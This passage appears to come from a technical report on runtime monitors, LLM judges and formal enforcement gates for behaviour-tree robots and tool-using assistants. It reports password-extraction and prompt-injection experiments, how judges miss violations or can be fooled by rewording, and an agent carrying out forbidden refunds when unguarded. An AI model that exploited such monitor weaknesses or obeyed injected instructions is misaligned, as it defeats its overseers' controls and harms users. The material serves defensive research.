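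Serbinowska, Potteiger and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, generate monitors whose verdict the tree can use. The designer writes a property in temporal logic, and a program turns it into an automaton. The monitor tracks every state the automaton could be in and reports a violation when none are left.

Their example is a drone that normally moves two squares at a time. One monitor reports when the next move would hit an obstacle. The other reports when the drone is about to reverse direction, because with two-square moves it can jump back and forth past its goal forever. After either report, the drone moves only one square.

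The paper calls the second one a liveness monitor but notes that its rule, "never reverse direction", is a safety property. Obeying it does not in general ensure that a drone arrives. Proving arrival requires running the tree and the monitors through the model checker together. This check confirmed that the drone avoids obstacles on the grids tested. Proving that it always arrives took about 25 minutes on the easiest grid, 9 by 9 squares, and the researchers did not complete this proof for any other grid.

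### What the proof assumes

A proof about a tree with a neural-network leaf holds only under several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The network always gives the answers in the table | Engineers retrain it, or it chooses its output partly at random, as language models usually do |
| It has few enough possible inputs to list | It reads camera images or text |
| The inputs describe the real situation | A sensor is wrong |
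| The environment model includes everything that can happen | Someone picks up a joypad |
| Nodes return at once and nothing changes during a tick | A slow condition delays the tick |

The limit on inputs alone excludes most of the learned agents in this report. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰. BehaVerify can also describe a network by formulas instead of a table, but the published experiments don't use those modes.

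A designer can avoid all assumptions about the network by letting the model checker treat the leaf as a free choice among the actions that the wrapper allows. If a safety property holds for every possible choice, it holds for any learned agent. Liveness properties can fail under this treatment. In another of BehaVerify's examples, a drone on a grid without obstacles picks an arbitrary direction at each tick. The model checker confirms that the drone *can* reach its goal from every state, but rejects the claim that it always *will*, because it might fly north and south forever.

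The same would apply to the cup robot. With an arbitrary policy in "place cup", a model checker could still prove that the tree stops ticking the policy whenever someone comes too close, but not that the cup ever reaches the table. To prove that, the designer has to assume something about the policy, or give it a time limit and back it up with a proven controller that can finish the job, as in the pendulum tree.

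## How reliable the conditions themselves are

A model checker can prove that the cup tree never ticks the arm while the condition "nobody within half a metre" returns Failure, but it doesn't prove that the condition's result is correct. If a laser scanner at ankle height misses someone leaning over the table, the condition returns Success and the arm moves, even though the tree has worked as designed.

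A tree enforces the computed predicate and not the fact it stands for. Write p for the fact and p̂ for the computed answer. The tree ensures that the action runs only when p̂ is true. This protects people only if

p̂ ⇒ p

in every state that can occur. Whether a designer can rely on that depends mostly on where the answer comes from.

### Records, sensors and judges

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) describes an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. It must not email private data to anyone who is not on an approved list, its transfers to any one recipient must stay under a daily cap, and it must send nothing more once the user revokes access. A program can check the cap and the revocation exactly, using a running total and a flag. Whether an email contains private data depends on what the text means, so that check needs a judge, a learned model that can be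 wrong. Checks that rely on physical sensors fall somewhere between these two in reliability.

| Source | Example | How it goes wrong | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact record | Recipient on the approved list | The record is out of date or someone has tampered with it | Restrict who can change it |
| Physical sensor | Nobody within half a metre | The reading is slightly off, or the sensor can't see the person | Add a margin, or a different kind of sensor |
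| Learned judge | No private data in the email; the cup is stable | The model misreads some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which | Measure its errors on realistic cases |

Even with exact records, the daily cap needs a trusted clock, because an agent that could choose the date of a transfer could give itself a new allowance at any time.

A designer can add a margin for a sensor error of known size, as with the battery gauge, but not for a judge's error, because a small change in wording can move an email from a high risk score to a low one.

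Many rules combine an exact part with a judged part, and it helps to test the exact part first:

Fallback(recipient on the approved list, no private data in the email)

The judge then checks only emails to people who are not on the list, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar order of checks for the company's coding agent. Tools that can't change anything run without a judge, and so do edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo. A judge checks most other actions, such as shell commands.

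### Passwords behind a judged condition

In Dendron, Kelley builds a judged condition from a multiple-choice question. The node calculates the probability the language model assigns to each permitted answer, such as "yes" or "no", and the designer specifies which answers count as Success. Such a node can recognise "peace out!" as a goodbye without a list of phrases. The designer needs to choose the permitted answers with some care, because if the model gives "PC" a much higher probability and the list includes "computer" but not "PC", the node may select a different answer from the list.

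Kelley tested such a node on six small open models in 2024. Each model had a password in its instructions and an order not to reveal it. Kelley wrote six questions designed to extract the password, and GPT-4 produced 20 variations of each, making 120 attacks. In the behaviour tree, a condition node first checked whether the user was requesting the password or the instructions. If so, a separate action handled the request. Otherwise, the model answered as usual.

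The table shows how often each model kept the password secret. In the third column, each model was its own judge, and in the fourth, MixTAO, the best judge of the six, judged for all of them. The last column shows how well each model separated attacks from harmless prompts, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Model | No tree | Tree, own judge | Tree, MixTAO as judge | Quality as a judge |
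|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 41.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.90 |
| Starling | 71.7% | 95.8% | 100.0% | 0.91 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 23.3% | 97.5% | 55.8% | 0.94 |
| Mistral Instruct | 67.5% | 100.0% | 95.8% | 0.54 |
| MixTAO | 24.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.98 |
| Vicuna | 80.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.77 |

The improvement is large, but these success rates count only attacks. A judge that treated every message as an attack would score 100% but make the agent useless. Mistral may have come close to this, since its tree never leaked the password even though it was hardly better than guessing as a judge. Even a perfect score on 120 attacks is not a guarantee, because the true failure rate could still be about 2.5%.

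Kelley does not explain the 55.8% for OpenHermes, and a weak judge does not seem to account for it. Given the same attacks, the same judge should let the same messages through for every model. OpenHermes revealed the password 53 times, so the judge must have let at least 53 attacks through. But MixTAO, which revealed the password in three quarters of attacks when it had no tree, did so only twice behind the same judge. Something else probably differed in the OpenHermes run.

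### Misses and false blocks

Later work measures both kinds of error a judge can make. The miss rate β is the share of violations that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate α is the share of permitted actions that it stops. Suppose an email judge gives only three scores, distributed as in this invented example.

| Score | Violating emails | Harmless emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
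| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

A gate that blocks only high scores misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless emails. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5% of violations and blocks 20% of harmless emails, and it can catch every violation only by blocking every email.

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to such gates. For information I, let roc_I(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule based on I can achieve with a miss rate of at most β. The best rule blocks the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, choosing at random in borderline cases if necessary. A wrapper that reads the score twice or tests it in another part of the tree is still a rule based on the score. Therefore, no wrapper around this judge that misses at most 5% of violations can block fewer than 20% of harmless emails.

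These rates can be hard to tolerate when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 emails are violations, this gate stops nine or ten of them, along with 198 harmless emails.

A designer can do better only with a judge that makes fuller use of the same record, or with new information. Ray's experiment with 123 tool calls from AgentDojo shows how much the information matters. Each call appeared in two records, one where the user had asked for it and one where the request came from an untrusted tool result. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance at telling the two versions apart, because the calls were identical. When the judges also saw the source of the request, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest.

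Extra information can make an actual model less accurate, even though it never makes the best possible rule worse. Anthropic's judge is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It missed the fewest violations when it wasn't given the user's messages, but then it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

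As with two postconditions, a second judge can catch what the first one misses if their errors differ, but it also adds false blocks. Suppose each judge falsely blocks 5% of permitted actions and the gate blocks an action whenever either judge does. If their errors are independent, the gate falsely blocks 9.75% of permitted actions.

### A judge in everyday use

The judge in Claude Code works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first has flagged, so it can release an action but never catch one that the first stage missed. Anthropic reports these error rates:

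| Stages | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real unauthorised actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but it also more than doubles the number of misses. The test included only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

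The alternative is often to have a person approve each action, but people make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. The judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so someone with more at stake, such as an accountant approving real payments, may well be more careful. A condition node that relies on a person's approval still needs testing, like any other condition node.

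Outside researchers also inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Errors over many steps

A judge's misses add up over many steps, like the small risks that a probabilistic shield accepts. If an agent proposes a violation at every one of H steps, and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss is

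1 − (1 − β)^H

With a 5% miss rate and 20 steps, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each step has only a probability q of being a violation, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

With q = 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. To keep the risk at 5% over 20 violating steps, the judge must miss no more than about 0.26% of violations.

False blocks accumulate in the same way. If 0.4% of harmless calls are blocked, an agent that makes 200 of them has a 55% chance of at least one false block. In Claude Code, the agent usually only has to make one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

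At ten ticks per second, the detector has 20 chances to miss a person who stands next to the arm for two seconds. If its errors were independent, the arm would probably move at least once, but only for about a tenth of a second at a time. However, successive camera images are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the person in one image will often miss them in the next. The arm then moves on fewer of these occasions, but when it does, it may keep moving until the person leaves. Requiring three images in a row with no person detected before the arm starts helps against random errors, but not when the camera can't see the person.

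### A certificate for the miss rate

Ray also describes a way to choose the judge's threshold so that the risk of a miss stays below a stated limit δ. It uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

1. Collect n examples of violations and have the judge score each one.
2. Divide the permitted risk δ by the number of steps H.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down.
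4. Block every action that scores at or above the k-th lowest score in the examples. If k is zero, block everything.

Suppose there are 99 examples, one step and a 5% limit. Then k is 5, and the gate blocks every score from the fifth-lowest upwards. If the next violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It gets through only if its score is below that of the fifth-lowest example, which has a probability of at most 5%. For several steps, the method adds the risks of each step, so the errors don't have to be independent.

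The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that future violations are statistically like the examples. A new language model, a new tool or a change in the company's business can make this false. A calibrated threshold also does not protect against someone who words a message to make the judge misclassify it. The 5% is an average over all the example sets that the designer might have collected, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 5%.

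The certificate also doesn't guarantee that a gate is useful. Ray's main test covered 23 open and commercial judges and 132 items from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray used half of the items for calibration, and 17 or 18 of those were violations. At a 5% limit, this makes k 0.9 or 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so all 23 gates blocked everything.

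A 5% limit on one step requires at least 19 calibration examples, and the same limit over 20 steps requires at least 399. A designer can avoid the larger number by calibrating on whole recorded tasks, but then future tasks must resemble the recorded ones from start to finish.

With a 10% limit, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items. With a 20% limit, it missed 13.8%, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so even this result does not confirm that the gate met its limit. The calibration method itself seems sound, since a 5% limit led to an actual risk of 4.9% in a 20-step simulation with known score distributions.

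The AgentDojo items were instructions without context, so they were hard to judge. A judge with 7 billion parameters did much better on 60 hand-labelled tool calls, missing 6.4% and falsely blocking 3% at a 10% limit. Llama Guard, the safety classifier used in some of the gates described earlier, flagged 85% of the violations among those tool calls but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, with about the same false-block rate. An error rate measured on one kind of violation is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another.

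### Why a gate has to run during the test

All these calculations assume the agent's proposals are fixed, but an agent that is blocked will do something else next. Ray proves that tests without the gate can't reveal the consequences of blocking. For example, two payments assistants might behave identically until they are blocked. After a block, one proposes only harmless actions, while the other may try a new forbidden payment. Recordings made without a gate contain no blocks, so they look the same for both assistants. Yet the second needs more blocking to stay safe, which will also stop more of its harmless proposals.

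Keeping a record of what the gate has blocked can therefore help. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, a blocked agent gets one more try. The judge always gives the second proposal the same score, but that proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first one looked risky and 2% of the time if it didn't. With the risk limited to 5%, the best gate that uses this record blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best gate with one fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

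Ray then ran a small language-model agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate. Each setup had 949 episodes, and every episode included an attack. The gates used judges with 7 and 3 billion parameters.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge blocked most attacks, but it also blocked most other calls. If each attack depended on one particular call that the agent tried only once, blocking 78% of calls at random would be enough to reduce 45 successful attacks to about 10. In the office tasks, none of the 560 attacks succeeded even without a gate, yet the gate blocked 85% of calls, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The effect of the 7-billion-parameter judge was not statistically clear, and Gemma-2-9B did not significantly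 reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried.

In a second run of 389 matched episodes, the gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only with the gate. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate prevented 29 attacks and another 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does later. Some of these may be due to chance, because the agent's results also varied between runs without a gate, with 45 successful attacks on these tasks in the first run and 38 in the second. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these attacks.

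### Judging whether a robot has succeeded

Robots increasingly use vision-language models to check conditions such as "strawberry in blender", as in the smoothie experiment by Suzuki and colleagues. Two studies from autumn 2026 measure these models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. The models did well when they could see which object had moved and poorly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model exceeded 60% on precise assembly tasks.

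Balanced accuracy matters here because ordinary accuracy can be misleading when most attempts in a test have the same outcome. One specialised model had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its original test were failures. In FailBench it called almost everything a failure, and its balanced accuracy was 51%. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from.

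The reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, one of the stronger models, suggests a bias towards "success" in doubtful cases. In one attempt, some grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them on the table. The model had all three views and still answered "success". For a postcondition, a false "success" is more dangerous than a false "failure". If the judge passes one in ten failed strawberry attempts, as assumed earlier, 19% of reported successes are false. If it passes one in four, 37% are false.

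Simple remedies bring modest gains. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78% in that test, compared with 76% for the best model alone. Cropping the video to the part that shows the result raised Gemini's score from 77.3% to 79.7%.

Newer models do very well in some settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared three of them with RoboJev-27B, an open model trained for this purpose. The first column covers a low-cost arm called the SO-101, including some recordings from the same physical setting as part of RoboJev's training data. The second covers eight settings that were not in that data. The comparison is not quite fair, because RoboJev received at least ten images of each attempt and the others only four.

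| Judge | SO-101 arm, 268 attempts | Other settings, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev's probabilities also become less reliable in new settings. The average gap between its predicted probability of success and the actual success rate grew from 3 percentage points on the SO-101 to 15 elsewhere. A threshold that works for one robot may be wrong for another, so a designer needs labelled recordings from the robot that will use the judge.

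Images don't always show whether the robot succeeded. A human reviewer could not clearly tell in 65 of 200 public robot videos. On the other 135, the judges were right 93% to 94% of the time. The designer has to decide what a condition node returns when the outcome is unclear. Ten images from a long attempt can also miss a brief spill or collision, and Chen warns that neither a low average error nor high confidence makes such a model a safety monitor.

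## Which properties a perfect runtime check can enforce

Even if every condition always gave the right answer and the payments assistant could not bypass the wrapper, the checks could not enforce some requirements. A gate that allows or blocks payments can't make the assistant confirm them to the supplier afterwards, and a monitor can't determine from one run whether the wording of an email depended on a confidential figure.

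### Traces, soundness and transparency

A trace is the sequence of actions that take effect, such as "look up invoice, pay, confirm". It may be finite or, for an assistant that never stops, infinite. A requirement permits some traces and forbids the rest. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can turn into a permitted trace, and every other finite beginning is a good prefix. A requirement is a safety property if every trace it forbids has a bad prefix.

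A gate is sound if the resulting trace satisfies the requirement whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets the agent's proposals through unaltered whenever they already satisfy the requirement. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that blocks every payment soundly enforces the approved list, and one that allows everything is transparent. Transparency is relative to the rule as written, so a transparent gate can still refuse genuine invoices if the rule is too strict.

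### Monitors that stop a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has access only to the steps taken so far, which restricts it in three ways. It must evaluate each execution separately, without access to others. It can't allow a forbidden beginning on the grounds that later steps might correct it, because the program might stop first. And it can reject a forbidden execution only within a finite number of steps. Schneider shows that any requirement that fits these restrictions is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

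One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service. It can't guarantee the service, because the seller can simply do nothing.

Blocking more actions never violates a safety property, so several monitors in a row enforce all their rules together. Designers can therefore write and review the three preconditions of the cup tree separately. Liveness properties don't combine this way, since two monitors that each leave a way to finish the task may together block every way to finish it.

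### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), describe edit automata, which can suppress an action and insert it later. For example, such a monitor can enforce the requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the assistant proposes a payment, the monitor reports the payment as accepted but sends nothing to the bank. When the assistant proposes the confirmation, the monitor releases both in order. If no confirmation ever comes, the payment is never sent, so the requirement still holds.

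This requirement is not a safety property, since an unconfirmed payment could always be confirmed later. It is what Ligatti and colleagues call a renewal property. An infinite trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Each time the proposals so far form a permitted trace, the monitor can release everything it holds, so it eventually releases every permitted trace in full. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

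A small change to the requirement takes it out of this class. Suppose that each payment needs its own confirmation and that payments overlap:

pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, pay D, confirm C, …

The assistant eventually confirms every payment, but after the first step at least one is always unconfirmed. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where it can release what it holds, so nothing gets paid. Ligatti and colleagues give an equivalent example in which a program opens and closes resources, and two resources are enough to cause the problem.

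Delaying an action also works only if nothing needs its effect in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues concede that a monitor can't pretend to send an email if the program then waits for the reply. The payments assistant has the same problem if its confirmation must quote the bank's transaction number, which doesn't exist until the money has moved.

The edit-automaton model leaves out the results of actions, but most software expects every call to return one. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors that must return a result for each action can still enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties. For a held payment, an accurate result would be "queued", and the assistant would have to be able to continue after receiving it.

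### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Most gates in agent systems don't hold actions back, and they can't undo a call once it has taken effect. Ray proves exactly what such gates can enforce. Take any requirement that permits at least one trace, and a fixed set of predicates that are always right. A deterministic gate can enforce the requirement soundly and transparently if and only if

- the requirement is a safety property, and
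- the gate has the kind of memory needed to recognise its good prefixes.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the trace so far and blocks an action exactly when adding it would create a bad prefix. The resulting trace has no bad prefix, so it is permitted under a safety property, and the gate is sound. A permitted trace has only good prefixes, so the gate blocks none of its actions and is also transparent.

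For the other direction, suppose a sound and transparent gate exists for a requirement that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace x has no bad prefix.

1. Let the agent propose the actions of x one after another.
2. At each step, the trace so far and the proposed action are also the beginning of some permitted trace, because x has no bad prefix.
3. If the agent were following that permitted trace, transparency would oblige the gate to allow the action.
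4. The gate decides from the past and the proposal alone, and these are the same in both cases, so it allows the action here too.
5. The whole of x therefore goes through, although it is forbidden, and the gate is not sound after all.

The memory condition follows because the gate can serve as the recogniser, accepting a finite sequence of actions if it allows every action in it. Transparency makes it accept every good prefix, and soundness makes it reject any sequence that contains a bad prefix.

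The paper's version of this argument contains a small error. Ray defines a sound gate as one whose trace contains no bad prefix, then states in the proof that x has a bad prefix, although x was chosen to have none. Under Ray's definition, a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The proof works if soundness means that the trace satisfies the requirement, as defined above.

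Ray uses this requirement as the counterexample that separates gates from edit automata. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate must decide immediately whether to allow it. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with any assistant that would have paid and then confirmed, which is permitted. If it allows the payment, the assistant may stop there and leave the payment unconfirmed. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a gate that never alters permitted traces must allow the payment with probability one. Letting the gate replace a call with a different one doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable properties either, although it can hinder the agent less than a plain block.

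A designer can change the action or the requirement. A single tool could make the payment and then send the confirmation, so that sending it no longer depends on the assistant, though the mail server could still fail. Or the gate could enforce "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This rule is a safety property, and it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment at a time.

### What the gate has to remember

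Many ordinary condition nodes fail the theorem's second condition. Suppose the assistant may pay out at most 100 a day, but the tree tests only whether each payment is at most 100. Payments for three invoices could each pass the test and together exceed the daily limit.

| Payment | Amount at most 100? | Paid so far | Paid so far + amount at most 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | 0 | Yes, 60 |
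| 30 | Yes | 60 | Yes, 90 |
| 20 | Yes | 90 | No, 110 |

The test in the second column allows all three payments, which total 110. No other test on single payments would work, because whether a payment of 20 is permitted depends on what came before it. Remembering a few recent payments isn't enough either. A gate that adds the new payment to the last four would allow payments of 19 indefinitely, because any five total 95, even though the sixth brings the day's total to 114.

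A counter on the blackboard solves the problem:

Sequence(paid today + amount ≤ 100, add amount to paid today, pay)

The tree adds the amount to the counter before it pays. If the program crashes between the two steps, the counter is too high, which may block a permitted payment but never allows a forbidden one. Two copies of the assistant would have to share the counter and do the test and the addition in one transaction, as with the account balance.

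The agent must not be able to change the counter. Schneider lists this isolation among the assumptions behind any monitor, but a blackboard that every node can write to, like Dendron's, doesn't provide it. The counter must also keep its total when the tree restarts, or the agent gets a new allowance after every crash.

A per-recipient cap needs a separate counter for each recipient. In Ray's construction, the counter's label includes the day, so each new day starts a new counter and no counter has to be reset.

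With correct predicates, this counter keeps the assistant under its cap however many payments it proposes. Dantas and colleagues write that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. That may be true of the systems they reviewed, but it is not a limit of the method.

### Rules about order

Rules such as "log in before reading an order" also need memory, though usually less. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a gate built for such rules. Under one of the paper's customer-service rules, the agent may read an order's details only if an earlier identity check returned the ID of the order's owner. A flag recording only that someone has logged in would let one customer read another's orders. A behaviour tree could store the verified customer's ID on the blackboard and compare it with the ID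 of the order's owner.

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas. Before each call, it uses Z3, an automatic solver, to check whether the trace with this call added can still be continued in a way that satisfies all the rules. If it can't, the language model has to generate something else. With open models, Agent-C can discard part of a half-written call and have the model continue from there, but with commercial models it has to request the whole call again.

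A solver that looks for a continuation satisfying every rule can catch conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule requires an email after every payment and another forbids email once the assistant has closed its mail account. The solver would then reject closing the account while a payment email is still due, though neither rule mentions that case.

Agent-C also accepts rules about what must happen later, such as "after opening a file, close it", but it has trouble enforcing them, as the theory predicts. An open file can always be closed later, so this rule alone never blocks a call. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error. The proof that whole runs comply covers only those that end without such an error, so Agent-C detects that the rule was broken but doesn't enforce it. A rule of this kind also can't refer to the result of the later call,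 so it can require the agent to call `confirm` but can't require the call to succeed.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They counted a task as a success if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The models they used are all old by now.

| Model and domain | Runs that followed the rules, no guard | Success, no guard | Success, Agent-C |
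|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the rules, as expected from a gate that rejects any call that breaks them, so the success rates are more informative. The smaller model's success rate rose a great deal, but Sonnet's gain on the airline tasks was less than one task in 50. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, a simpler rule-based guard called AgentSpec succeeded slightly more often than Agent-C, at 38.7%, although it let some violations through.

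In another 17 retail tasks, the simulated user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as sending a refund to the wrong account. Sonnet carried out the harmful request in five of them without a guard and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C also slowed ordinary tasks, which took Qwen3-32B 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard.

### Checking the rules in advance

A perfect gate enforces the rules as written, including the mistakes in them. Kamath and colleagues had Sonnet write the retail rules from the policy text, and a small agent then scored exactly as well as with handwritten rules. But Dantas and colleagues report that, on another benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A program that inspects rules before anyone relies on them would therefore be useful.

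A basic question for such a program is whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since rules that never do are probably wrong. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a rule can simulate one instruction of a program with each action and block when the program halts. Deciding whether this rule can ever block anything would mean deciding whether the program halts, which no general method can do.

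This doesn't make the rules any harder to enforce, because the gate only has to update two counters with each call.

Ray also identifies a class of rules for which a program can always answer the question. In these rules, counters can only go up, each test compares one counter (plus the proposed amount) with a fixed number, and each recipient's counters are independent of everyone else's. With a cap of 100 in whole units, all totals above 100 are equivalent, so the program needs to consider only 102 cases. Since the same rule applies to every recipient separately, checking one recipient is enough. The analysis needs a reasonable amount of memory (it is in PSPACE) but may take a very long time.

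This class covers daily caps, login before access, and "send nothing after the user revokes permission". It excludes "refunds to a customer never exceed that customer's purchases", which compares two growing totals. A gate can easily enforce that rule, and someone may well be able to analyse it by hand, but Ray's general method doesn't apply to it.

### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose the assistant can read the company's salary list and answers suppliers' emails, which must reveal nothing about salaries. In one run it reads the list and then writes to Hartley Paper, "We will pay you on Friday." Whether this reveals anything depends on what it would have written if the salaries had been different.

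Suppose one assistant always promises Friday in its emails, while another promises Friday if the salary bill is above 8,000 and Monday otherwise. When the bill is 9,000, both produce the same trace, but only the second assistant leaks information about the bill. A monitor has to treat identical traces alike, so it will be wrong about one of the assistants. A perfect test for private data in the email doesn't help, because the word "Friday" isn't private data.

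Schneider concludes that information flow is not a property of single executions, and that no monitor of the kind he studies can enforce it exactly. He also notes that a set of executions can be free of leaks while a subset of it is not, so blocking can cause a leak. If a gate held back emails only when the salary bill was above 8,000, a supplier could learn something about the bill from the missing reply.

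A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule. Schneider's example is "no sending after a file has been read", which needs only one bit of memory. Once the payments assistant had opened the salary list, the gate would block all its email for the rest of the session. This prevents the leak but also stops the first assistant's harmless email.

Other substitutes are less restrictive. The company could use two assistants, one that can read salaries but can't send email, and one that can send email but never receives anything derived from the salaries. Or it could run a second copy of the assistant with invented salaries and send only that copy's emails, which can't depend on the real figures because the copy never had them. This requires running the assistant twice, and any email that legitimately needs a real figure will be wrong.

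### Deadlines that something can still meet

A gate can't enforce "the assistant eventually confirms each payment." Adding "within ten minutes" makes it a safety property, but Schneider noted that a monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit were ten program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program before the tenth.

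Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), generalise this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a safety property by blocking actions only if every violation results from an action it can prevent. It can enforce "No login for three time units after a failed attempt" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "Deliver within three time units of a request" because it cannot stop the clock. Basin and colleagues also show that a program can decide whether a requirement is enforceable if a finite automaton describes it, but not for the richer class of context-free languages.

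As with the clock tick, the wrapper can observe a person stepping towards a moving robot arm but can't prevent the step. The half-metre rule therefore needs a margin, or a shield that looks ahead.

To enforce a deadline, the wrapper must be able to act by itself. *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (ETH Zurich, 2022) studies enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima et al., 2025) presents EnfGuard, a tool that can issue commands at any time, not only in response to an action. A wrapper with this ability could wait nine minutes and then send the confirmation itself.

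Even a perfect check can enforce a deadline only if some controller can still meet it. Suppose the cup has to be on the table within 120 seconds, and a proven backup controller needs at most 45. The tree has to hand over a tick or two before second 75, to allow for delays. If it waits until the 120 seconds are up, the deadline has already been missed. The backup also can't deliver the cup if the learned policy has already broken it. If someone stands beside the arm for the full two minutes, the robot can't meet the deadline without breaking the half-metre rule, so the designer has to decide which requirement takes priority.

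### Six common requirements

In the table below, a plain condition tests the proposed action and the current state, without using stored history or a model of what may happen next.

| Requirement | Formal class | Is a plain condition enough? | Memory or model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed-tool list: the assistant calls only listed tools | Safety | Yes | Only the list |
| Ordering: identity check before reading an order | Safety | Only if the current state already records the earlier step | A flag or a stored ID |
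| Cumulative cap: at most 100 a day | Safety | No | A counter the agent can't change, and a trusted clock |
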